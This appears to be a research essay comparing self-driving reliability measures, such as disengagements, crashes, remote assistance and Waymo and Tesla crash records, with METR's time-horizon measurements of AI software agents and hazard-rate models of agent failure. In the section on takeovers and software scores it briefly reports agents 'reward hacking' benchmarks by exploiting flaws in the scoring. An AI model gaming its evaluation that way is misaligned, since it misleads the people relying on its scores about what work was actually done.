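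Even the corrected interval for Pony AI may be too narrow. According to Hong and colleagues, all the company's events in the first 200 days came from two cars that had hardly driven. The very high starting rate, and therefore much of the apparent improvement, depends on those two cars. The correction widens the interval but doesn't remove whatever caused the events to cluster. Pan and colleagues name changes in routes and fleet make-up as possible causes.

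The Tesla tracker probably has the same problem, since one owner can log the same failure on every commute. If its events cluster as much as Waymo's did, the error of ±18% for v13.2.9 becomes about ±26%. Checking this would require daily or monthly counts of events and miles for each version. Pan and colleagues could do this check for California because the state's files are in DR-AIR, a public collection of reliability data that Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) set up in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*.

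## Measuring reliability when no human driver is in the car

A car with nobody in the driver's seat has no takeovers to count, so the measure behind METR's driving horizon can't be used for the best self-driving systems. Researchers mostly count crashes instead. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles by the end of September, enough to estimate a rough crash rate but not a reliable injury rate. Crashes are better evidence of safety than disengagements, but there is no fixed ratio for converting a crash rate into a disengagement rate.

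### What can count as a failure

California dropped its disengagement reports in April 2026 because it thought they revealed little about safety, and it now collects several other counts. The definitions below come from the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and, for commercial services, its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Event | What counts | Which cars must report it |
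|---|---|---|
| Collision | A crash that meets the federal reporting rules | All |
| System failure | A malfunction that stops the system driving reliably, if the person at the wheel takes over because of it | Test cars with a safety driver, and commercial Level 3 cars |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, can't continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless test cars and commercial Level 4 and 5 cars |
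| Hard braking | Speed drops by at least 3 metres per second (7 mph), with braking above 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Test cars |
| Remote assistance | A person elsewhere gives the car information or advice but does not drive it | None |

System failures can't replace disengagements as a measure for driverless cars, because the definition of a system failure requires a person at the wheel. For test cars, though, the new rule fixes a weakness of the old one by requiring companies to report a system failure even if a simulation predicts that it would have had no consequences.

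An immobilisation is the closest equivalent to a disengagement, because a person has to rescue the car. Companies must also report how many miles their commercial cars drive, so the state can calculate miles per immobilisation for Waymo's whole California service, which it could never do for disengagements.

The count will still miss some failures. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road because the traffic lights were out, but according to the California State Assembly they eventually completed their trips. A car that gets going again by itself doesn't meet the definition. But activists in 2023 immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and those cases would count if someone had to retrieve the car.

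The threshold for hard braking is about half the acceleration of gravity. Braking that hard is dangerous if the car behind can't stop in time, and rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving crashes that companies reported to California from 2018 to 2022. But hard braking can also be the right response, for example to avoid hitting a child, so companies have to report what kind of object triggered it, or that the system recognised none.

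### How often driverless cars need remote help

California distinguishes a remote assistant, who advises the car, from a remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates it in real time. Waymo describes its remote staff as assistants whom the car contacts for information in unusual situations, and cites an independent audit of the programme. Waymo doesn't say on its safety page how often its cars contact them, and California doesn't require that figure in its new reports.

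The missing figure could greatly change the driving horizon. Suppose a car asks for advice every 100 miles and has an injury crash every 1.5 million miles, about Waymo's rate. At 30 miles an hour, its 50% horizon is 2.3 hours if every request counts as a failure, and about 35,000 hours if only injury crashes do. Waymo's 19,234 test miles per disengagement in 2025 would give about 440 hours. As with Tesla's takeovers, which events should count depends on whether the goal is to measure independence or safety.

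In crash reports, Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote driver was in control. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the remote driver took over. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describe no such crash. This suggests that Tesla relies more on remote driving, but crash reports can't show how often remote drivers take over, because they don't cover remote driving that ends safely.

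### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has driven 92 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The rates below include every crash, regardless of fault. The crash counts are estimates derived from Waymo's published rates and reductions.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
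|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | about 13 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The reduction in serious crashes is the least certain because it is based on about three events. If the human benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

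Waymo's advantage also depends on the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes compared with a predicted 169, a reduction of only 48%, and these made up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car ahead but has less control over whether the car behind hits them.

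### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark matters as much as Waymo's own crash count. Its construction takes four steps:

1. Take police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, for passenger vehicles on surface streets.
2. Count the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has had one per 100 miles. For the whole US in 2022, this gives one crashed vehicle per 300,000 miles, compared with one crash per 540,000.
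3. Raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, on a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.
4. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

Without the correction in step 3, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would still be 74%, down from 82%.

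Location makes a larger difference. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, mostly because the human rates differ. Comparisons of Waymo's record over time would need to allow for its changing mix of cities.

David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, says we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver (Fortune, 2026). He has a good case if crashes of every severity are counted. In 41% of the vehicle and single-car collisions that Waymo reported, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph, and there is no reliable count of such minor bumps between human drivers.

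His doubt is harder to justify for injury crashes. The benchmark would have to be 5.6 times too high to cancel Waymo's advantage. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, but human crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more night driving than private cars, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. The newness of Waymo's cars doesn't explain much of the advantage either. In an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than those in recent models.

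A fairer objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the benchmark includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In other research, Waymo has compared its cars with a model of an alert, sober driver. But nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

The rule that bounded the failure rate of Tesla testers in Nevada also gives the distance m that a car must drive without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is below r per mile:

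m = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to the US fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years. Less severe crashes are more frequent, so they require much less driving:

| Outcome | Human rate, per million miles | Failure-free miles needed |
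|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death (US average) | 0.0109 | 275 million |

If there were one death, the car would need to drive about 435 million miles to pass the same test, and if there were two, about 580 million. Even a car with half the human fatality rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

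Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the requirement even without any deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to test for a difference in fatalities, and includes fatal crashes in its count of serious crashes. The California State Assembly's June 2026 paper lists two deaths in federal crash reports from all self-driving companies since 2021. The US average is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, because it includes rural roads and freeways.

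The calculation assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo pools miles from all its software and hardware versions to get enough data, so its crash rate is an average across versions. If the latest version were much better or worse, the average would change slowly. This makes it hard to calculate a doubling time from crash rates, because that requires a separate estimate for each version or year.

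### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began running robotaxis without safety monitors, the people who watch from the front seat, on 22 January 2026. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be operating without them. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reported only eight active cars in Austin over seven days in September.

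Tesla's mileage implies that many more cars were driving elsewhere. The company announced on 3 September that it had passed one million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Motorhead puts the total at nearly two million by the end of that month. If each car drove 300 miles a day, adding about 900,000 miles in four weeks would take more than 100 cars.

The table combines Tesla's mileage with crash counts from Fortune (2026) for the period with monitors and from Motorhead for the driverless cars. The intervals reflect only chance variation.

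| Period | Miles | Crashes | Miles per crash | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | about 800,000 | 14 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Driverless, to late July | 380,000 | 9 | 42,000 | 22,000 to 92,000 |
| Driverless, August and September | about 1.6 million | 15 | 107,000 | 65,000 to 190,000 |
| Driverless, total | about 2 million | 24 | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

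Tesla's robotaxi crashes per mile fell by more than half, although Motorhead argues that crashes are rising faster than mileage. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage grew even faster. Chance could just about explain the fall in the crash rate, and removing the monitors had no clear effect in either direction.

Tesla's summary of its driverless record is too favourable. Its AI chief told investors in July that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). Federal records show nine driverless crashes by the end of that month, so Tesla presumably considered them too minor to be notable.

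Fortune calculated that the robotaxis with monitors crashed about eight times as often as human drivers, using a human rate of one crash every 500,000 miles. That is close to the national rate if each crash counts once, but counting every vehicle in a crash gives one per 300,000 miles. The federal government estimates that people don't report 60% of crashes that only damage property. If the same share of all crashes goes unreported, the per-vehicle figure drops to about 120,000 miles. The robotaxis with monitors would then crash about twice as often as human drivers, and the driverless ones about one and a half times as often. Even this comparison puts Tesla at a disadvantage, because its robotaxis drive mostly in cities and the company has to report very light contacts.

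Injury crashes would be a better test, but there are too few. At least one of the 24 driverless crashes put someone in hospital. If that was the only one with an injury, the rate is 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 2.8. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is well within that interval, and the human benchmark for Austin, 3.25, is just above it.

*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) says that the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, had eight crashes in its first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says that four happened on driverless trips, all at about 5 mph or less, and that the two with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver aboard. Some of the eight crashes may also be among Motorhead's 24.

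### Why disengagements do not convert into crashes

A driverless car's crash rate can't be estimated from the ratio of disengagements to collisions in supervised driving, because the only collisions counted are those that drivers failed to prevent. With 5.3 million supervised miles per major collision and 1,950 miles per critical disengagement on v14, Tesla has about 2,700 critical disengagements for each major collision. The driver took over in all of those disengagements, so the ratio doesn't show how many would have led to a crash without a driver.

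Without a driver, the crashes that takeovers had prevented would happen too. If a fraction q of critical disengagements would otherwise have ended in a major collision, then

major collisions per mile = 1 / 5,300,000 + q / 1,950

| Share of critical takeovers that prevented a major collision | Miles per major collision without a driver |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 million |
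| 1 in 100 | 190,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 19,000 |

Tesla advertises that FSD (Supervised) has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, which implies a human rate of about one per 590,000 miles. A driverless car would match that rate if one in 340 critical takeovers had prevented a major collision. If the share is higher, the car would have more major collisions than a human driver. The tracker's data can't be used to determine the share, and its volunteers may not drive like the owners whose driving produced Tesla's collision figure.

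The ratio also differs between companies. Waymo's driverless cars have a crash with an airbag deployment about every 3.4 million miles, and its test cars had a disengagement every 19,234 miles in 2025. That is about 180 disengagements per airbag crash, compared with Tesla's 2,700 per major collision. The gap is partly because Waymo defines a disengagement more strictly, and partly because nobody was aboard to prevent the crashes in Waymo's count. The ratio also need not stay constant as a system improves. For example, an update that stops a car hesitating at junctions could halve its disengagements without preventing any crashes.

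### Simulating what would have happened

Engineers can also estimate the missing fraction q with the simulated replays that Waymo used to filter its reports to California. If they replay a takeover many times without the driver's action, the share of runs that end in a collision estimates the chance that the takeover prevented one.

Adding up these chances gives the expected number of crashes. Suppose a test fleet has 100 takeovers in two million miles. In the simulator, 90 of them never lead to a crash, eight lead to a crash in 5% of runs, and two lead to a crash in half of runs. The expected number is 8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.4 crashes, or about one per 1.4 million miles. This method can give a usable estimate before the fleet has had any crashes.

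The estimate depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave. In the example, the two worst takeovers contribute 1.0 of the 1.4 crashes. If the simulated drivers brake a little sooner than real ones would, that contribution could fall to almost zero. The company also builds the simulator and has an interest in the result. One check would be to predict a driverless service's crash rate from simulated takeovers and compare the prediction with the rate later observed.

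Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is good evidence that the software avoids mistakes that kill people today. It is much weaker evidence about mistakes that only software would make, because records of human crashes don't include them.

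## Comparing a driving horizon with a software horizon

A driving horizon and a software horizon both estimate how much human working time an AI system can get through before it has a 50% chance of having failed. That makes them reasonable to compare, but longer software tasks are also harder, software agents can correct their mistakes, and people judge failure differently in the two domains. The comparison also depends on the required success rate. By the usual formulas, a software agent with a 40-hour horizon has a longer horizon than Tesla's v14 at 50% success but a shorter one at 80%. It is unclear how much shorter it would be at 99%, because curves that fit the software data equally well give very different estimates at that rate.

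### The case for the comparison

METR accepts mean time between failures as a valid measure of self-driving. In other domains, it tests whether longer tasks are harder for the AI. It excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the length of a task divided the odds of success by less than 1.28. The typical figure for METR's software tasks is 1.8. If a car has a constant hazard rate and a 50% chance of completing a drive, it has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long, so doubling the length divides the odds by three. Driving therefore passes the test easily, although the figure of three comes from assuming a constant hazard rate, not from comparing long and short drives.

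In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein described the intuition that a task's length should roughly reflect how many actions it takes, regardless of how much expertise it needs. Rein admitted that this is hard to pin down, and the interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave a counterexample. People who can solve a simple differential equation may take about as long to do it as other people take to multiply 67 by 34 by hand, yet the equation is harder. Driving mostly avoids this problem because the skills needed to get a licence are enough for nearly every mile. By Rein's standard, time may therefore be a better measure of task length for driving than for software.

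### Longer software tasks are also harder

In one of METR's longest tasks, the agent must find two inputs that give the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting data. Rein said that this task depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions. The fifth hour of a motorway drive doesn't require comparable expertise from a self-driving car.

Kwa and colleagues measured part of this effect by rating tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a need to coordinate with others in real time. Longer tasks tended to be messier. Among tasks of the same length, each extra kind of messiness lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. A city drive would have at least four of the 16 kinds. It is a real-life task, its surroundings change, and the car has to coordinate with other road users and can't go back to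 the start and try again. All four are present from the first minute, so a longer drive isn't messier in these ways.

A doubling of the horizon therefore means different things in the two domains. A car that fails half as often per mile can drive twice as far at any given success rate, but a software agent that makes half as many slips may still fail at longer tasks if tasks twice as long include new problems that it can't solve.

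METR's curve shows success falling more slowly with length in software than in driving, the opposite of what the above would suggest. With the typical slope of 0.6, an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks at twice its horizon and 23% at four times. A car with a constant hazard would complete 25% and 6% of drives of those relative lengths. This is probably because software tasks of the same length differ enormously in difficulty, so an agent can reliably complete some tasks that are much longer than others it never completes.

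### Software agents can correct their mistakes

In one run that Kwa and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added code in the wrong place, failed several times to repair the file with an editing command, and then rewrote the file from scratch. The final score does not reflect the earlier errors.

Agents now keep repeating actions that don't work much less often. This caused 12 of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and two of 32 by OpenAI's later o1, though o1's failures came on harder tasks.

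Better recovery can lengthen a horizon even if the agent makes just as many mistakes. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake per ten minutes of human working time and corrects 90% of them. It has one uncorrected mistake per 100 minutes, which gives a 50% horizon of 69 minutes. If it learns to correct 95%, the horizon doubles to 139 minutes.

Cars can also recover from mistakes. A car that misses a turn can find another route, and one that brakes late may still stop in time. The tracker records no failure if the driver does nothing, but a nervous driver ends the attempt by taking over before the car has had a chance to recover. When cars get better at late recovery, the driving horizon lengthens only if drivers learn to wait, while a software score reflects the same kind of improvement immediately. This could make the measured growth in driving too slow relative to software, though drivers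 becoming more trusting would have the opposite effect.

### Takeovers are predictions and software scores are outcomes

Because drivers often take over when nothing bad would have happened, counting takeovers makes the driving horizon too short as a measure of safety.

Software scores err in the other direction, because the finished work is usually checked by a program, which may pass work that a person would reject. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Its staff also look for reward hacks, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescore the runs where they find one. Rescoring corrects for outright cheating, but not for unusable work that passes the tests.

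One could make the two horizons comparable by having an expert watch each software agent and stop it as soon as it seemed to be going wrong. The expert would probably have stopped Claude 3.5 Sonnet during its failed repairs, so a run that eventually succeeded would have counted as a failure. One could instead score drives by their outcome. For Waymo, counting injury crashes instead of test disengagements lengthens the horizon from about 440 hours to about 35,000. That is more than six doublings, or over ten years of progress at METR's rate for Tesla.

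Comparing the lengths of the driving and software horizons is of little use unless both define failure the same way. It is safer to compare their growth rates, as long as each definition stays equally strict over time.

### A 50% success rate means different things

A software agent that succeeds half the time can be useful, because someone can check its work and throw away the failures before they do any harm. Running it again helps less if it consistently fails some tasks. If GPT-5 always solves a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solves another third, and has an even chance on the rest, a second attempt raises the share solved from 50% to 58%, compared with 75% if it had an even chance on every task.

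A car without a driver needs a much higher success rate. The constant-hazard formula gives the driving horizon for any required chance of success p. For METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, the horizon is

t = h / 2^(L / 0.6), where L = ln(p / (1 − p))

and h is the 50% horizon. At 99% success, L is about 4.6, so the horizon is 7.7 halvings shorter, or about 200 times.

The table applies both formulas to Tesla's v14, which has a driving horizon of 34 hours, and to an imaginary software agent with a horizon of 40 hours. Forty hours is about one working week, the horizon Faisal reports for the best recent models.

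| Chance of success | Driving horizon | Reduction from 50% | Software horizon | Reduction from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34 hours | – | 40 hours | – |
| 80% | 10.9 hours | 3 times | 8.1 hours | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.1 hours | 7 times | 3.2 hours | 13 times |
| 99% | 29 minutes | 69 times | 12 minutes | 200 times |
| 99.9% | 3 minutes | 690 times | 49 seconds | 2,900 times |

The software agent has the longer horizon at 50% success and the shorter one in every other row. On these curves, the driving horizon is longer at 99% success whenever the software horizon at 50% is less than about 2.9 times the driving horizon at 50%. For 99.9% success, the threshold is about 4.2 times. If the software horizon doubles every 3.6 months, though, it would grow by a factor of 2.9 in under six months.

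The required success rate doesn't change the doubling time for driving or software, provided each curve keeps its shape, but it greatly affects the wait for a useful system. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Toby Ord calculated that the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, assuming a constant hazard and a doubling every seven months. If the horizon instead doubles every 20 months, METR's figure for Tesla, the delay is about ten years.

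### The software figures at 99% are extrapolations

The tracker's ordinary drives come close to measuring the 99% driving horizon, but the 99.9% software horizon is far outside what METR can measure. METR's tasks of under a minute are mostly single steps, such as picking a file from a list, and success on those tells us little about how well an AI would handle small pieces of a week-long project.

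A few failures on easy tasks can also distort the whole curve. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them, which makes the fitted slope shallower. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) demonstrates this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. The analysis changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Extending the two curves to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds for the real data and about four minutes for the altered data.

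METR also tried a curve that never exceeds 99.5% success, based on research suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. This curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the standard one. If it is right, these agents have no 99.9% horizon, because their success rate never gets that high, however short the task.

Errors in the human times, which have no comparable counterpart in a car's odometer readings, flatten the curve further. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about three times the true length of the task. It also estimates that correcting for such errors might raise the 80% horizon by roughly 20%, though it could not rule out any increase from zero to 50%.

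### Ord's half-life and Hamilton's declining hazard

The order changes in the table because the two domains use different curves. If software agents also had a constant hazard, a lead at 50% success would be the same at every other success rate. Ord argued in 2025 that their hazard is roughly constant. He found that an exponential curve, with one parameter instead of two, fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve. The exponential curve implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

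Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. This also suggested that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict that they complete about 6% at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20%.

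In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) tested the idea with the Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the hazard change:

S(t) = e^(−(t / λ)^k)

λ sets the timescale and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but k did not change consistently with model size. Taken at face value, these results mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the start of a task, and that this effect is stronger for people.

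In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that agents probably don't have a constant hazard, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. If so, agents would do better than his earlier formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% divides the horizon by about 1,160 when k is 0.6, by 200 on the logistic curve, and by 69 with a constant hazard. The 40-hour agent would therefore have a 99% horizon of about two, 12 or 35 minutes, respectively. Tesla's 29 minutes is longer than the first two figures and shorter than the third.

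The existing data don't show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve fits better. Each fitted better for seven of the 14 language models in Hamilton's analysis, because the curves nearly coincide at middling success rates. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR's suite has 228. Ord puts the 99% horizon under the Weibull fits at a twentieth of the logistic figure. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve but calls horizons at that success rate "deeply uncertain".

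### Why horizon curves cannot settle the dispute

Even a perfectly measured curve would not show whether the hazard falls within a task. Suppose an agent fails on average once every ten hours on easy tasks and once every hour on hard ones, at a constant rate, and that half the tasks of each length are easy. It succeeds on 64% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, it would succeed on 40% of two-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 48%. The hazard therefore appears to fall in the second hour, although it is constant within every task.

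Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proved it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026). In a model where tasks differ by a hidden difficulty factor, a Weibull curve with a fitted k of 0.6 could come from tasks whose true k is 0.6 or higher. METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 is compatible with any true k of at least 0.87, so the hazard within a task might fall slightly, stay constant or rise steeply. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's values for the best models.

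This matters to someone choosing which tasks to hand over to an agent, though it doesn't change the horizons in the table, which depend only on the overall curve. In the example, the 99% horizon is about one minute for a random task but six minutes for a task known to be easy. If agents instead became more reliable as they worked, picking easy tasks would help less. A robotaxi company makes the same kind of choice when it starts in a district with simple roads.

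Running each task several times helps test whether the hazard changes within tasks. In the example, the chance that two attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed is 48%, the same as the chance of completing a two-hour task once. The two chances are equal for any mixture of constant hazards. Double successes are more common than single successes on two-hour tasks if the hazard rises within tasks, and rarer if it falls.

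Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. The hazard seemed to rise for all five leading models in the older suite and for nine of ten in the newer one. But when Zhao kept only the tasks in the newer suite that people had timed, none of the ten models showed a clear rise.

The test also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a similar one-hour task. Zhao checked this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of 24 and 48 arithmetic steps in which the first 24 were identical. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of the 48-step task. A second model showed the same effect. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second.

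So longer tasks can make even their early steps harder, and we can't tell from a score given at the end whether this happened or the hazard rose during the task. These were artificial chains of arithmetic, so the size of the effect in METR's tasks is unknown. But the possibility leaves both Ord's original explanation and his revised one unproven.

### What mile-by-mile driving logs could show

A failed software run normally produces one recorded result, which doesn't show when the decisive mistake happened. A driving log can record where each takeover happened, and the drive usually continues afterwards, so one trip can provide data on several failures. The Tesla tracker already records these locations.

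Zhao's paper includes a test that suits such records. If the average hazard doesn't rise during a drive, the chance of getting through the whole drive is at least the square of the chance of getting through the first half. On a 20-mile commute with v14.3, which has one disengagement of any kind about every 41 miles, about 78 of 100 drives should reach the tenth mile without one. If the hazard doesn't rise, at least about 61 should reach the end. If only 45 did, the second half would be more dangerous than the first.

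The drives have to follow the same route, because mixing easy and hard routes would recreate the problem with software tasks. Owners who log their daily commute already provide such repeated drives. One owner's log would contain too few critical disengagements, about one per 100 commutes, but Tesla's fleet records would contain many.

Takeovers might become more frequent in the second half of a commute because it ends in a city centre. To separate the effect of the road from that of the miles already driven, one could compare takeover rates at the same junction when it comes two miles into some drives and 60 miles into others. Equal rates would suggest that the rise comes from the road rather than the earlier miles. This comparison needs a record of every pass through the junction, with or without a takeover, but volunteers' reports of problems leave out the uneventful ones.

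Software benchmarks could collect similar evidence. Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, and building tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps. Few real projects divide into steps as neatly as a road divides into miles, so this would be easiest with tasks that researchers design for the purpose.

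## Testing explanations for the slower growth in driving

According to METR's figures, growth was about 0.6 doublings a year for Tesla's driving horizon and 2.8 for software since 2023. No single explanation accounts for the difference. The best-supported one is that a car's remaining failures are rare and varied, so each improvement takes more driving to find and learn. Driving also lacks a trustworthy score that is easy to obtain, which probably adds to the difference. Benchmarks may exaggerate progress in software, but nobody has measured well by how much. Tesla's lag behind Waymo explains less than it seems to, because Waymo's figures grew no faster in the years with the best data.

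### Tesla as a stand-in for the leader

When Thomas Kwa posted a preliminary version of METR's comparison online, one reader objected that it should track the best system in each field, and so should use Waymo's numbers instead of those from Tesla's programme, which the reader called a notorious failure. Kwa replied that he would love to have Waymo's numbers, but that the company published crashes and injuries, apparently only since September 2024, and not disengagements. He had seen claims such as one disengagement every 17,000 miles, but didn't believe them without a precise definition. That figure matches Waymo's reports to California for 2022 and 2023, which used a legal definition of disengagement.

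The reader was probably right that Tesla was behind. Fortune reports that, by Tesla's own figure, human drivers have one minor collision every 229,000 miles. At that rate, they would have three or four over the distance in which Tesla's monitored robotaxis had 14 crashes.

But a company that is behind can still improve quickly by copying what worked for the leader. Waymo's distance between disengagements doubled every 24 months from 2016 to 2019, so using Waymo for those years would have given slightly slower growth than METR's doubling time of 20 months. Waymo's later figures show even slower growth, but they are distorted by changes in what the records count.

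Tesla may also lead at a different task, driving anywhere with a person supervising. Roth argues in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* that Waymo has to map each new city before it can drive there, while Tesla trains one network for any road. If so, Waymo's lead is in driving without a person in chosen cities. Karpathy also considers Tesla's approach more scalable, though he is not a neutral source because he used to run Tesla's self-driving work.

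Waymo could resolve most of the uncertainty about these explanations by publishing its remote-assistance requests per mile for each year on one fixed set of streets. If that rate had halved every few months, METR's slower trend would describe Tesla's system rather than self-driving cars in general.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the work is a "march of nines". He said that a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. Around 2014 he had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car and thought the technology was very close.

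Taken literally, the march of nines implies steady exponential growth for a team that works at a constant rate, because each nine cuts failures tenfold, which is 3.3 doublings of the distance between them. It doesn't imply that this growth is slow. Karpathy recalled getting through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, which is a doubling every six to nine months, similar to the rate for software tasks since 2019. At METR's 20 months per doubling, a single nine takes five and a half years. Both rates may be right, since Karpathy wasn't sure of the count and the tracker doesn't cover most of his years at Tesla.

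Karpathy's "march of nines" explains why a product can come a decade after an impressive demonstration. It would explain a slower doubling time only if each added nine of reliability took longer in driving than in software. Karpathy gives no reason why it would, and he thinks production software needs the nines too.

Rarity could be that reason. The events that a car most needs to learn from hardly ever appear in its data, a problem researchers call the "curse of rarity." Suppose ten common faults each cause a takeover once every 10,000 miles, and 1,000 rare faults each cause one every million miles. Each group produces one takeover per 1,000 miles, so the car averages 500 miles between takeovers. Fixing the ten common faults doubles the distance to 1,000 miles. Doubling it again means fixing 500 of the rare faults, and recording 100 takeovers from any one of them takes 100 million miles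 of driving, compared with one million for a common fault.

A large fleet can partly make up for this. Briefly's *Tesla owners surpass 8 billion miles driven on FSD Supervised* relays yearly mileages shared by Sawyer Merritt, who follows the company closely. Dividing them by the tracker's distance for a version from the same year gives a rough number of critical takeovers:

| Year | Miles on FSD | Miles per critical disengagement | Implied critical disengagements |
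|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 80 million | 128 (v10.12.2) | 0.6 million |
| 2023 | 670 million | 208 (v11.4.4) | 3.2 million |
| 2024 | 2.25 billion | 273 (v12.5) | 8.2 million |
| 2025 | 4.25 billion | 444 (v13.2) | 9.6 million |

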